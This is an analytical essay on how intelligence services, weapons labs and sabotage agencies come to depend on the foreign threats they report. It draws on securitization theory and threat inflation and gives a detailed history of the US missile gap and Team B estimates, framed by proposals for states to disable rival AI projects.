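# Organizations with a stake in threats against rival technology programs: from the missile gap to AI

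## How an organization can come to depend on a threat

Many governments maintain organizations whose work depends on a foreign technological threat. Intelligence services watch a rival's weapons programs, laboratories design arms to match them, companies build those arms, and a few agencies try to sabotage the rival's program. All of them gain money, staff and standing from the threat, and they usually also tell political leaders how big it is. President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex (the armed services, arms makers and legislators who share an interest in military spending) is the best-known statement of concern about this conflict of interest, which extends well beyond arms makers.

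The conflict of interest matters most when rivals try to settle. Suppose a state gives an agency a sabotage mission, meaning a standing assignment to disrupt, or prepare to disrupt, another state's technology program. The agency hires specialists, works its way into the rival's networks and suppliers, and becomes good at sabotage. Some years later, the two states negotiate an agreement to stop the dangerous work, let inspectors check that they have stopped, and end the sabotage. Will the agency resist the agreement? This question is now practical because several proposals from 2025 and 2026, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have states stand ready to disable each other's most advanced AI projects.

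Overstating a threat and fighting an agreement are separate kinds of conduct, and an agency can do either without the other. Weapons scientists might oppose a treaty without exaggerating the threat. An intelligence service might exaggerate for a decade and then give up its program without complaint because the president has offered it a new one. Students of bureaucratic politics, who explain government decisions as bargains among agencies with different interests, would expect resistance. That is a reasonable first guess, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of conduct.

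### Turning a problem into a matter of survival

Securitization theory, developed in Copenhagen, is the best-developed account of how an issue moves outside ordinary politics. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the steps in this process.

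The process begins when a speaker claims that some development endangers the existence of something the audience cares about, such as the state, its citizens or a civilization. (The theory calls the endangered thing the "referent object".) The speaker can be a president, but Buzan and his co-authors also count bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The attempt fails unless the audience accepts the description of the danger and the extraordinary measure that the speaker wants. If the audience accepts both, leaders can do what ordinary politics would have blocked or slowed, such as spending money without the usual hearings or acting in secret.

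Wæver had worked out the core of this a few years earlier in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 essay that treated saying "security" as an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who says the word claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger. Wæver saw that those who run the state can easily abuse this claim for their own purposes, and he doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it.

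Calling a problem a security threat also helps determine who gets the work, even when the threat is real and nobody lies about it. In September 2014 Barack Obama called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a potential threat to global security, made it a national security priority and announced a military command center in Liberia. Baele and Thomson treat this as a clear case of securitization. They also report Stefan Elbe's warning that when leaders securitize a disease, the response shifts from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations.

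Sabotage fits the sequence closely. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, is national survival or a technological lead that officials treat as equivalent to it. The exceptional measure is a covert attack on another state's laboratories in peacetime. The audience is unusually small because officials cannot seek public support for a secret program. It consists of a head of government, a few ministers and perhaps some legislators with clearances.

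In Thierry Balzacq's version of the theory, a small audience matters a good deal. Balzacq argued in 2005 that the Copenhagen account was too mechanical, as if the right words from the right person were enough. He gave the audience an active part and stressed the setting and the balance of power between speaker and listeners. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) recounts an episode from 1947 in which a member of the audience told the speaker what would work. President Harry Truman wanted money to hold off communist movements in Greece and Turkey, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, purportedly told him to "scare the hell out of the American people".

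Didier Bigo's work on migration focuses on security professionals instead of speeches. He argued that police, customs officers, intelligence services and soldiers looking for a role after the Cold War produce insecurity. They build databases, exchange information and fears with each other, and apply the authority they earned against terrorists and spies to new targets. Bigo tied this directly to their competition for budgets and missions. Balzacq (2010), writing with Bigo and others, agreed with Wæver that people construct security socially but found the Copenhagen approach far too focused on discourse. Their account is more useful for understanding a sabotage agency, because such an agency rarely gives speeches. Its claim to continued support rests on the access it already has inside the rival's networks, the staff it has trained and the contracts it has signed.

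This account cannot show whether a threat is real, because a state that faces a genuine missile program and a state that has imagined one can go through the same steps. Wæver anticipated this objection and said he never meant to provide such a test. In his view, national security is a practice that states have developed among themselves, and it makes no sense to measure it against some "real or true yardstick". He wanted to show that governments choose whether to treat a problem as a security matter. Even when environmental damage is real, it matters whether they handle it through regulation or as a matter of defense, because talk of security brings with it the state's habits of threat and response.

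That reply works for Wæver's purpose, but it does not help anyone judge an agency's conduct, because that judgment depends mostly on whether the alarm fitted the facts. Rita Floyd tried to close this gap with a "just securitization theory", a set of conditions that together make a securitization morally right. One condition is that an existential threat objectively exists, so applying the theory again requires an objective measure of threat. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also leave motive unexplained. They list actors' reasons for securitizing as worth studying, but offer no theory of those reasons.

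### Threat inflation

Securitization theory never really caught on in the United States. Baele and Thomson count more than seventy articles on it in the European journal *Security Dialogue* since 1995, but three in the American *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*. American researchers more often work with a plainer idea, threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a 2009 collection edited by Thrall and Cramer, defines it as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". Its contributors offer four competing explanations. Realists emphasize the distribution of power among states, psychologists emphasize biases in judgment, constructivists emphasize shared identities and the language of danger, and students of domestic politics emphasize the groups that gain. Only the domestic explanation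 centers on organizations with something to lose.

Definitions of threat inflation differ on whether it requires an intent to deceive. Rosenberg uses the term only for knowing exaggeration and calls sincere alarm "threat emphasis", but admits that an observer can hardly tell the two apart without knowing what the speaker intended. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, does not require intent. For example, a warning to a beginner on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about skiers buried by avalanches in the Canadian Rockies may be true in every word, but it exaggerates the danger by leaving out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. The second definition is easier to use when comparing organizations. Under it, threat inflation means describing a threat as larger than the evidence available at the time supports, and the motive is a separate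 question.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution, any one of which is enough. The claims may go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. The speaker may assume the worst case on many largely unrelated questions, which is suspicious because honest mistakes should sometimes understate the threat. The speaker may accept weak evidence for alarm but demand strong evidence for reassurance. Or the argument may be circular, as when people cited Iraq's hostile intentions as proof that it had forbidden weapons, and the weapons as proof of those intentions.

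Kaufmann applied these signs to the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003 and found all four. He relied on what officials could have known beforehand, such as an October 2002 intelligence estimate which concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons. Kaufmann blamed the top officials, who he said picked intelligence for its political usefulness, and cleared the intelligence agencies. The Senate's intelligence committee, however, found in July 2004 that most of the major judgments in the same estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. Even in a case investigated this thoroughly, there is still a dispute about whether the exaggeration began with the agencies or with their principals, the political leaders and legislatures that agencies answer to.

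Kaufmann's signs rightly don't depend on how things turned out, because a forecaster may read thin evidence correctly and be unlucky, and a warning may prevent the thing it warns of. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, an article for military officers, offers President John F. Kennedy's prediction of up to twenty nuclear-armed states by 1964 as an example of careless worst-case thinking. There were five by then, so Kennedy was badly wrong about the date. The number has stayed in single figures ever since, but that is much weaker evidence against him, because governments that shared his fear later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and nobody knows how many states would have built weapons without it.

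Stigler's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis relies on hindsight. Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even. Stigler argues that the alarm over Soviet missiles in Cuba was misplaced because the Soviet arsenal later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 and the United States survived. That may be right, but Kennedy could not know what would happen over the next thirty years, and surviving a danger is weak evidence that it was small. Similarly, an agency's prediction can come true even if the agency had no good grounds for making it.

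### The analyst and the 100 missiles

Even an honest calculation can produce exaggeration. Suppose an analyst has to report how many missiles a rival has. Her best estimate is 100, and her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 50, so she thinks there is about a two in three chance that the true number is between 50 and 150. Suppose also that each missile by which she guesses too low does ten times as much harm as each missile by which she guesses too high, because surprise in war is worse than wasted money.

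What should she report? Imagine her raising the figure one missile at a time. Each step up costs one unit if the true number lies below her report and saves ten units if it lies above. Write F(r) for the probability that the true number is below a report of r. Going one higher pays as long as 10 × (1 − F(r)) is larger than F(r), and it stops paying when they are equal:

F(r) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The report with the lowest expected cost is therefore the 91st percentile of her distribution. On a bell curve that point lies about 1.335 standard deviations above the middle, so

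r = 100 + 1.335 × 50 ≈ 167.

She believes 100 and reports 167. Both the lopsided costs and the uncertainty push the figure up, as other values show:

| Cost of guessing too low, relative to too high | Percentile to report | Report if the standard deviation is 50 | Report if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 134 | 107 |
| 10 to 1 | 91st | 167 | 113 |
| 20 to 1 | 95th | 183 | 117 |

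Ignorance, then, inflates the estimate as much as fear does. With the same ten-to-one costs, better information cuts the report from 167 to 113, even if nobody changes their opinion of the rival. Verification (the monitoring and inspection by which parties check that an agreement is being kept) can therefore also lower estimates simply by making them less uncertain.

The true number will turn out to be lower than the number she gave ten times in eleven, so her record will look terrible to a critic who goes through her old reports. If a supervisor mistakes 167 for her best estimate, assumes the same uncertainty around it, and adds his own margin by the same rule, he will report about 234 to his superiors. Each of them has acted reasonably, but the figure is now more than twice what anyone with access to the evidence believes.

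Whether 167 is a good report depends on whose losses the ten measures. If the country would suffer ten times as much from a surprise, the analyst has been prudent, provided that she labels the number as a safe upper figure and not as her best guess. If the ten reflects what would happen to her career, the same 167 protects her and misleads her readers, who cannot tell from the number alone whether she was protecting the country or herself. The pressure is usually to overestimate. Rosenberg finds that officials can suffer much more for putting too few resources into a threat than for putting in too many, and Stigler adds that nobody celebrates a war that calm judgment avoided. There are exceptions. In 2012 Mitt Romney called Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States, Obama mocked him for it in a debate, and the overestimate hurt Romney.

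### What a mission does to an agency

An agency has more at stake in a threat than an analyst who worries about blame, and the Cato Institute chapter explains how that stake develops. A new agency secures its budget by reliably delivering what its founders created it to deliver. To do so, it settles on a doctrine, a set of connected tasks with specialists for each. The people who perform the most essential tasks rise to lead the agency, and they train their successors to value those tasks. A change of mission then threatens more than the budget, because it would put a different group of specialists in charge, and leaders seldom demote themselves and their protégés. So the agency talks up the danger that its doctrine fits, and when that danger fades, it looks for a similar one.

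A unit that does nothing but sabotage is therefore likely to insist more strongly that the threat it works against is serious than an intelligence service for which sabotage is one job among many. The Cato chapter draws this contrast between the US Air Force, which is large and unified, and the Coast Guard, which might hesitate to play up terrorism if counterterrorism pulled it away from patrolling harbors. Rosenberg similarly says that bodies governments set up against a single danger, such as the US National Counterterrorism Center, have a particular incentive to keep that danger looking serious. A government that gives sabotage to a dedicated unit may thus find the mission harder to end years later.

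Contradiction from other organizations should discourage an agency from exaggerating a threat. If the army overstates an enemy's strength to win money for soldiers, the air force may correct the figures to protect its own budget, and exporters may play down a threat when the response would close a market to them. An independent intelligence agency such as the CIA is meant to be accurate and will probably do better than a military service's own analysts. But the Cato Institute says the agency still moves toward the services' view, partly because they may persuade it and partly because it is reluctant to disagree alone.

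Secrecy weakens all of these checks. Few outsiders can test a claim about work inside a rival's closed laboratory, and an agency that has hacked the laboratory's computers may hold the only evidence.

The benefits of a threat-driven program go to a small number of people who know exactly what they stand to lose, while taxpayers don't organize against it because each pays too little to make a fight worthwhile. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, described the result as 1,001 unrelated decisions by services, contractors, unions, local politicians and newspapers that together have "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one". These interests remain after the threat disappears, and the Cato chapter suggests that they may become louder because its disappearance endangers them. An agreement that removes the threat would have the same effect, so alarm should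 rise as a settlement approaches, whatever the rival is doing. This prediction can be tested against history.

This is still an argument from incentives, illustrated with examples, and the Cato Institute concedes that people often serve the national interest even when it hurts their own. Stigler gives an example in which, by one account, the White House pressed in early 2008 for strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Among the officers who opposed them was Admiral William Fallon, the head of US Central Command, whose forces would have been at the center of any such campaign. The argument also may not apply to every country, because it assumes that the United States, protected by two oceans and a large nuclear arsenal, can misjudge threats without grave consequences. Such mistakes are more dangerous for states with strong enemies on their borders, so by this reasoning those states would be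 expected to debate threats more honestly.

### Groups that trade support

A single agency can seldom convince a whole government of a threat, but several interests can do it together. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how, as part of an account of why great powers keep expanding until they have provoked more enemies than they can handle. In his account, economic sectors and state bureaucracies each want a particular program but are too weak to get it alone, so they agree to back one another's programs, a practice political scientists call logrolling. In imperial Germany, one of Snyder's cases, landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia, while heavy industry and the navy got a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain. The partners, and the statesmen who held the coalition together, defended the package as a requirement of national survival because they could not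 easily defend it as an exchange of favors.

*China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a Duck of Minerva blog post on the theory, explains that none of the groups really wants a war, but their separate demands can add up to a far more hostile policy than any of them would have chosen.

Snyder also found that the people who spread these arguments often came to believe them, and so did the public. Leaders who had first used the arguments to win support could not then abandon them. Rosenberg describes Truman facing the same problem. He had presented communism as a global danger to win money for Greece and Turkey. His Republican opponents took him at his word and asked why he was not doing more for the Nationalists in the Chinese civil war. In 1948, to protect his plans for Europe, Truman approved aid to the Nationalists that he expected to be wasted.

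A sabotage mission's natural partners in this kind of trade would be the firms that supply its tools, the companies that compete with the rival, and the legislators whose districts house the facilities. Trades can also work in favor of an agreement, as when a president offers an organization money, programs or a new role in return for accepting it.

Snyder thought narrow coalitions did best where a few concentrated groups held power, and he expected open debate in democracies to expose their claims. Kaufmann wrote about Iraq partly to dispute that expectation. The White House could release favorable intelligence and withhold the rest, and the press, the opposition party and outside experts failed to correct for this. Debate over a covert program would be even more limited.

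### Whether agencies outlive their purpose

Arguments that an agency depends on a threat assume that losing the threat would endanger the agency. For a long time, the common opinion was that it would not, because government agencies never close. Herbert Kaufman (not the Kaufmann of the Iraq study) provided the best-known figures supporting that opinion in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that of 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, so only 15 percent had disappeared over a period that included the Depression and a world war.

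*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) came to nearly the opposite result, finding that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, gives the figure as 251 of 426, or 59 percent. The agencies that ended included the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science.

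Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman took the organizations that existed on one date and checked which of them still existed half a century later. He therefore missed any agency created and abolished between those dates, and the ones he began with had already survived their riskiest early years. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he counted the short-lived ones. Together, the two studies suggest that young agencies are shut down much more often than old ones. Neither study's totals separate security agencies from others, such as agricultural boards, which leaves some doubt about how well the figures apply to a sabotage unit.

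Lewis found that most agencies disappear, so an agency has reason to fight a treaty that could end one of its missions, especially if the agency was founded recently. Lewis also found that political turnover is one of the main causes of termination, with the risk rising when an agency's opponents come to power. But an agency can survive solving the problem it was set up to solve. The Cato Institute points to NATO, which has found various justifications for itself since the Soviet Union collapsed. An organization with supporters in office may therefore give up a threat calmly, because it expects them to find it something else to do.

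### Four questions for every case

A Soviet germ-weapons complex and a Californian AI company have little in common, and comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the organization stand to lose?
2. What did it do about the agreement?
3. Did its threat claim fit the evidence then available?
4. What decided the outcome?

An organization can lose budgets and contracts, but also its mission, a skill that fades without practice, or its authority as the only group that understands the problem. Other organizations could gain, for example by carrying out inspections. Conduct ranges from open support through lobbying and unfavorable testimony to secret violation, and an organization that complained but complied belongs in a different category from one that cheated. Kaufmann's signs can be used to assess the threat claim, taking into account the date of the evidence.

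The outcome should be examined separately because an agreement's failure is weak evidence that the agency opposing it was powerful. A laboratory may campaign against a treaty that a handful of senators would have blocked anyway. A military service may object strongly and still lose because the president overrules it or offers it something in exchange for its consent.

These questions don't cover whether the officials were sincere, because an organization's interests can shape even sincere beliefs. People who choose a career in weapons or intelligence tend to believe in the danger before they have a financial reason to. The organization then teaches them that its mission matters and promotes those who are good at carrying it out. The coalition partners Snyder describes came to believe their own publicity. An official with this background can honestly hold the opinion that suits the organization's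 budget.

Documents occasionally show what someone intended. Rosenberg quotes a memo in which Donald Rumsfeld, as secretary of defense during the Iraq War, urged his staff to "keep elevating the threat". Even so, he may have believed the threat was enormous.

Without such documents, an investigator has to rely on comparisons. The investigator can check whether analysts with no stake in the program read the same evidence the same way, whether the estimate rose in the month before a budget vote without new information about the rival, and whether the organization dropped its objections once it received its side payment. These comparisons help, but each result can have an innocent explanation. The outside analysts may have known less. A laboratory that drops its opposition to a treaty after receiving money for better monitoring may have been holding out for the money, or it may have thought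 all along that the monitoring was too weak.

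## The missile gap, 1957–1961

From late 1957 until the fall of 1961, many American politicians, officials and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. At the end of 1957, US intelligence agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four by then. The US Air Force, which ran the country's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, made the highest forecasts for most of those years and had the most to gain if people believed them.

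### The bomber gap

The Air Force had already made a similar mistake about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison bombers at an air show, and Air Force analysts guessed that about twice as many existed. They estimated future production from the floor space of the Bison factory, assuming two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and the opening of a second factory. They concluded that the Soviets would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 to attack the United States, so the figure seemed to confirm what the analysts already believed about Soviet aims.

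The CIA had no charter to analyze foreign armed forces, but its economists could study what those forces cost. They noticed that the tail numbers on photographed Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, with none in between. This suggested that the factory was building the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and that output was about half the official estimate. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small, but the economists turned out to be right. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

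The argument over bombers ended after the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Analysts could now drop their bomber forecasts and still believe that Moscow wanted a force able to cripple the United States. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

### How the estimates rose and fell

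The agencies put their joint forecasts into National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote. The table compares five of these estimates with what the Soviets deployed. The 1957 figures come from Garthoff. The 1960 figures come from two Office of the Historian documents, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figures and the Soviet deployment totals come from Bird and Bird, and the last estimate comes from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). From 1960 on, the figures are for missiles on launchers.

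| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Soviets had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | same | same | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| September 1961 | current strength | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 | 4 (mid-1961) |
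| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 | 91 |

In February 1960 the agencies' forecasts for the following year were still roughly the same, but their forecasts for later years differed because they disagreed about Soviet aims. Most thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming. The head of Air Force Intelligence thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it.

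A search for the missiles that spring did not narrow the differences between the services' estimates. An interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force had withheld its own long list of suspected sites, and the chairman of the interagency missile committee, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it in writing. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a program of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. The Army's intelligence chief argued that the lack of such signs was evidence against a large program. By August the Army and Navy had cut their estimate for mid-1961 from 140 missiles to 50, while the Air Force had raised its own to 200.

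### What each service stood to gain

A large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one, which meant money and prestige for the Air Force. The Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would fight a nuclear war, benefited even more from this argument. It could ask for more weapons because each Soviet missile was another target to hit and might destroy American bombers on the ground. Its intelligence officers told visitors that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that even Air Force Intelligence found hard to accept.

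The Army and Navy stood to gain from a low estimate of Soviet ICBMs. If the Soviets had only a few, the Air Force would lose its main argument for building several thousand of its own, leaving more money for the other services. The CIA had no weapons to buy, but its analysts wanted a role in military estimates, and correcting the Air Force was a good way to get one.

Everyone could see these motives, which made the Army and Navy's estimate less credible even though it was the closest to the truth. Kaplan reports that very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the two services seriously, partly because of their budget interests. Naval intelligence also had a poor reputation because its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Its low missile figure may have come as much from this habit of underrating the Soviets as from a better reading of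 the evidence.

No agreement to limit missiles was at stake, so the episode is evidence about whether the Air Force exaggerated the Soviet threat, but not about whether it would have resisted such an agreement.

### Symington, Alsop and Kennedy

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat with presidential ambitions, had been secretary of the Air Force under Truman. In the summer of 1958 his former assistant Thomas Lanphier told him that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. By then Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM and would sell more of them if the Soviet program was large. Symington took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles, who had the claim checked. Investigators confirmed that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs and suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted shorter-range missiles.

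Lanphier replied that Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile reliable, so six tests were too few for the 100 missiles that the official estimate expected by 1959 or 1960. He thought this proved that the CIA was missing tests. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the estimate was wrong.

Politicians continued to use the higher numbers. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s, as the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Kennedy had heard lower figures from Eisenhower's officials but chose to believe the Air Force. The columnist Joseph Alsop also promoted the gap until September 1961, when he leaked the news that it had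 collapsed.

Some of the confusion came from a change in what the estimates measured. Until January 1960, the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates then switched to how many they probably would build, which gave a lower number, and Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain the change. Outside experts had even less information. After 1958, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, received estimates only from the Air Force. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected 50.

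Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers, and the answer made him skeptical of the missile gap. But he could not explain his doubts in public without revealing American spy flights. In his last State of the Union message, on January 12, 1961, he called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap showed every sign of being one too.

In his farewell address on January 17, 1961, Eisenhower said the United States had for the first time created a permanent arms industry alongside a huge military establishment. He considered both necessary but asked Americans to guard against the military-industrial complex gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". He also warned that a scientific and technological elite might capture public policy. The word "unsought" fits the missile gap fairly well, since the Air Force, Convair and the Democrats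 could all promote the idea of a gap without coordinating.

### What the photographs changed

The CIA's U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and photographed the missile test ranges, but they missed most of the areas where the Soviets might deploy missiles. Eisenhower grounded the planes for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended on May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites.

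The United States had to search almost the whole Soviet Union to show that it had hardly any missile bases, though one good photograph could reveal a single base. The Corona satellites made that search possible. Their first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights. By the summer of 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to rule out many suspected sites and identify a few real ones, most of them still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Premier Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Moscow had decided to build very few and wait for a better model.

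The September 1961 estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, as saying that the Soviets actually had four ICBMs and the United States about forty. The Air Force still dissented from the estimate, arguing that the first Soviet ICBM had performed well in tests and so must have been deployed in "substantial" numbers. By then the Air Force was inflating the threat by at least one of Kaufmann's signs, because it accepted weak evidence for alarm over much stronger evidence for reassurance.

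### What the gap bought

In the panic after Sputnik, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The Air Force also dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air at all times, but it successfully resisted its advisers' recommendation to put bombers in hardened underground shelters. Officers cited the cost, perhaps $10 billion. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne patrols, which were better for the Air Force's budget.

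In 1961, photographs settled how many missiles the Soviets had and dispelled the missile gap. The United States still kept its new missiles, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in silos. For fiscal years 1967 to 1971, the Department of Defense recorded service proposals for strategic forces worth $50.5 billion, while Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. The president, his defense secretary and Congress had to decide how many missiles America needed, because photographs of Soviet missiles could not settle that.

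### What interest does not explain

Each service's estimate of Soviet missiles matched its budget interest, but all the estimates were much too high. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times the true number. The CIA's was about 37 times the true number, and even the Army and Navy, which had every reason to estimate low, forecast twelve times too many. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had no weapons to buy, made a forecast nearly as high as the Air Force's. Budget interests explain the agencies' disagreement much better than their shared error.

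That error had understandable causes. During most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no spies with access to the Soviet missile program. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power. Analysts also feared that an estimate that was too low could bring disaster, while one that was too high would only waste money. As in the example of the analyst and the 100 missiles, this gives an honest forecaster a reason to report a high number when the evidence is thin and to lower it as the evidence improves. The CIA's estimate for mid-1961 fell in this way, from 150 to between 10 and 25 in about thirteen months.

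Albert Wohlstetter went further and argued that American intelligence did not habitually overestimate Soviet forces. As a RAND strategist he had written "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a 1959 article warning that a surprise attack could destroy America's bombers. Kaplan says the article relied on the same pessimistic estimates as the missile gap. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter compared later American forecasts with what the Soviets actually deployed, and found that the forecasts had been too low for years.

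The record on missile numbers largely supports him. McNamara said in 1965 that there was no sign the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as America's. Garthoff counts 209 operational Soviet ICBM launchers for 1963 to 1965 and 1,450 in 1971, which was more than the United States had. Some forecasts were too low even during the missile gap. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. They repeatedly raised this figure, and the Soviets ended up with 709. Garthoff blames American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners shared their preoccupation with weapons that could cross oceans.

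Wohlstetter's critics questioned his choice of what to count. A reply in The New York Review of Books maintained that the previous twenty years, which included the missile gap, showed overestimation rather than underestimation. The argument continued in 2019 in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate*. Gregory Jones, who had helped Wohlstetter with the figures, wrote there that the articles were meant to supply facts and that Wohlstetter favored cutting both sides to equal, lower totals. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been one of Wohlstetter's original opponents, replied that Wohlstetter had counted missiles and ignored their quality. He wrote that American officials had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress in putting several warheads on each. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research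 group in Virginia, built on Wohlstetter's work to dispute the idea that American weapons programs drive Soviet or Russian ones.

Both sides can be right, because an agency can count too few missiles and overestimate what each one can do. But Wohlstetter's finding counts against the idea that interest alone produces inflated estimates. The services wanted new weapons as much in 1965 as in 1960, yet the missile forecasts were too low. A likely reason is that the CIA by then had its own photographs and a full part in military estimates. Satellites could show a silo under construction, but not how many more the Soviet leaders would order. Low forecasts did not necessarily hold down spending, since McNamara's department also studied threats larger than any in the official estimates.

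### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA argued that the agency had long underestimated the Soviets. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine its evidence and write competing assessments. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, Team B, which assessed Soviet aims.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the panel's account of its task, which was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates held. The panel said it had tried to be objective, but it was assigned to argue one side, and it examined Soviet aims without assessing the chances of achieving them. It also reviewed past estimates, some from as far back as the early 1960s, but not those from the years of the largest overestimates.

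Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The Air Force had been saying something similar in its footnotes since 1960. Some of the panel's reasoning was circular. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean they had already deployed one. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they had built by then, and treated the plane as a possible threat to the United States. Garthoff notes that the Soviets eventually deployed it for missions closer to home.

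Later evidence also undermined the main fear of the period, that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's ICBMs in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviets had roughly matched America's 2,200 in the mid-1970s and were adding about 500 a year, which would have brought their total to about 7,200 in a decade. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the "window of vulnerability" never existed. Team B's claim about what Soviet leaders wanted is harder to test. Soviet war plans did call for an all-out offensive in Europe, but Garthoff points out that the planners assumed the West would start the war.

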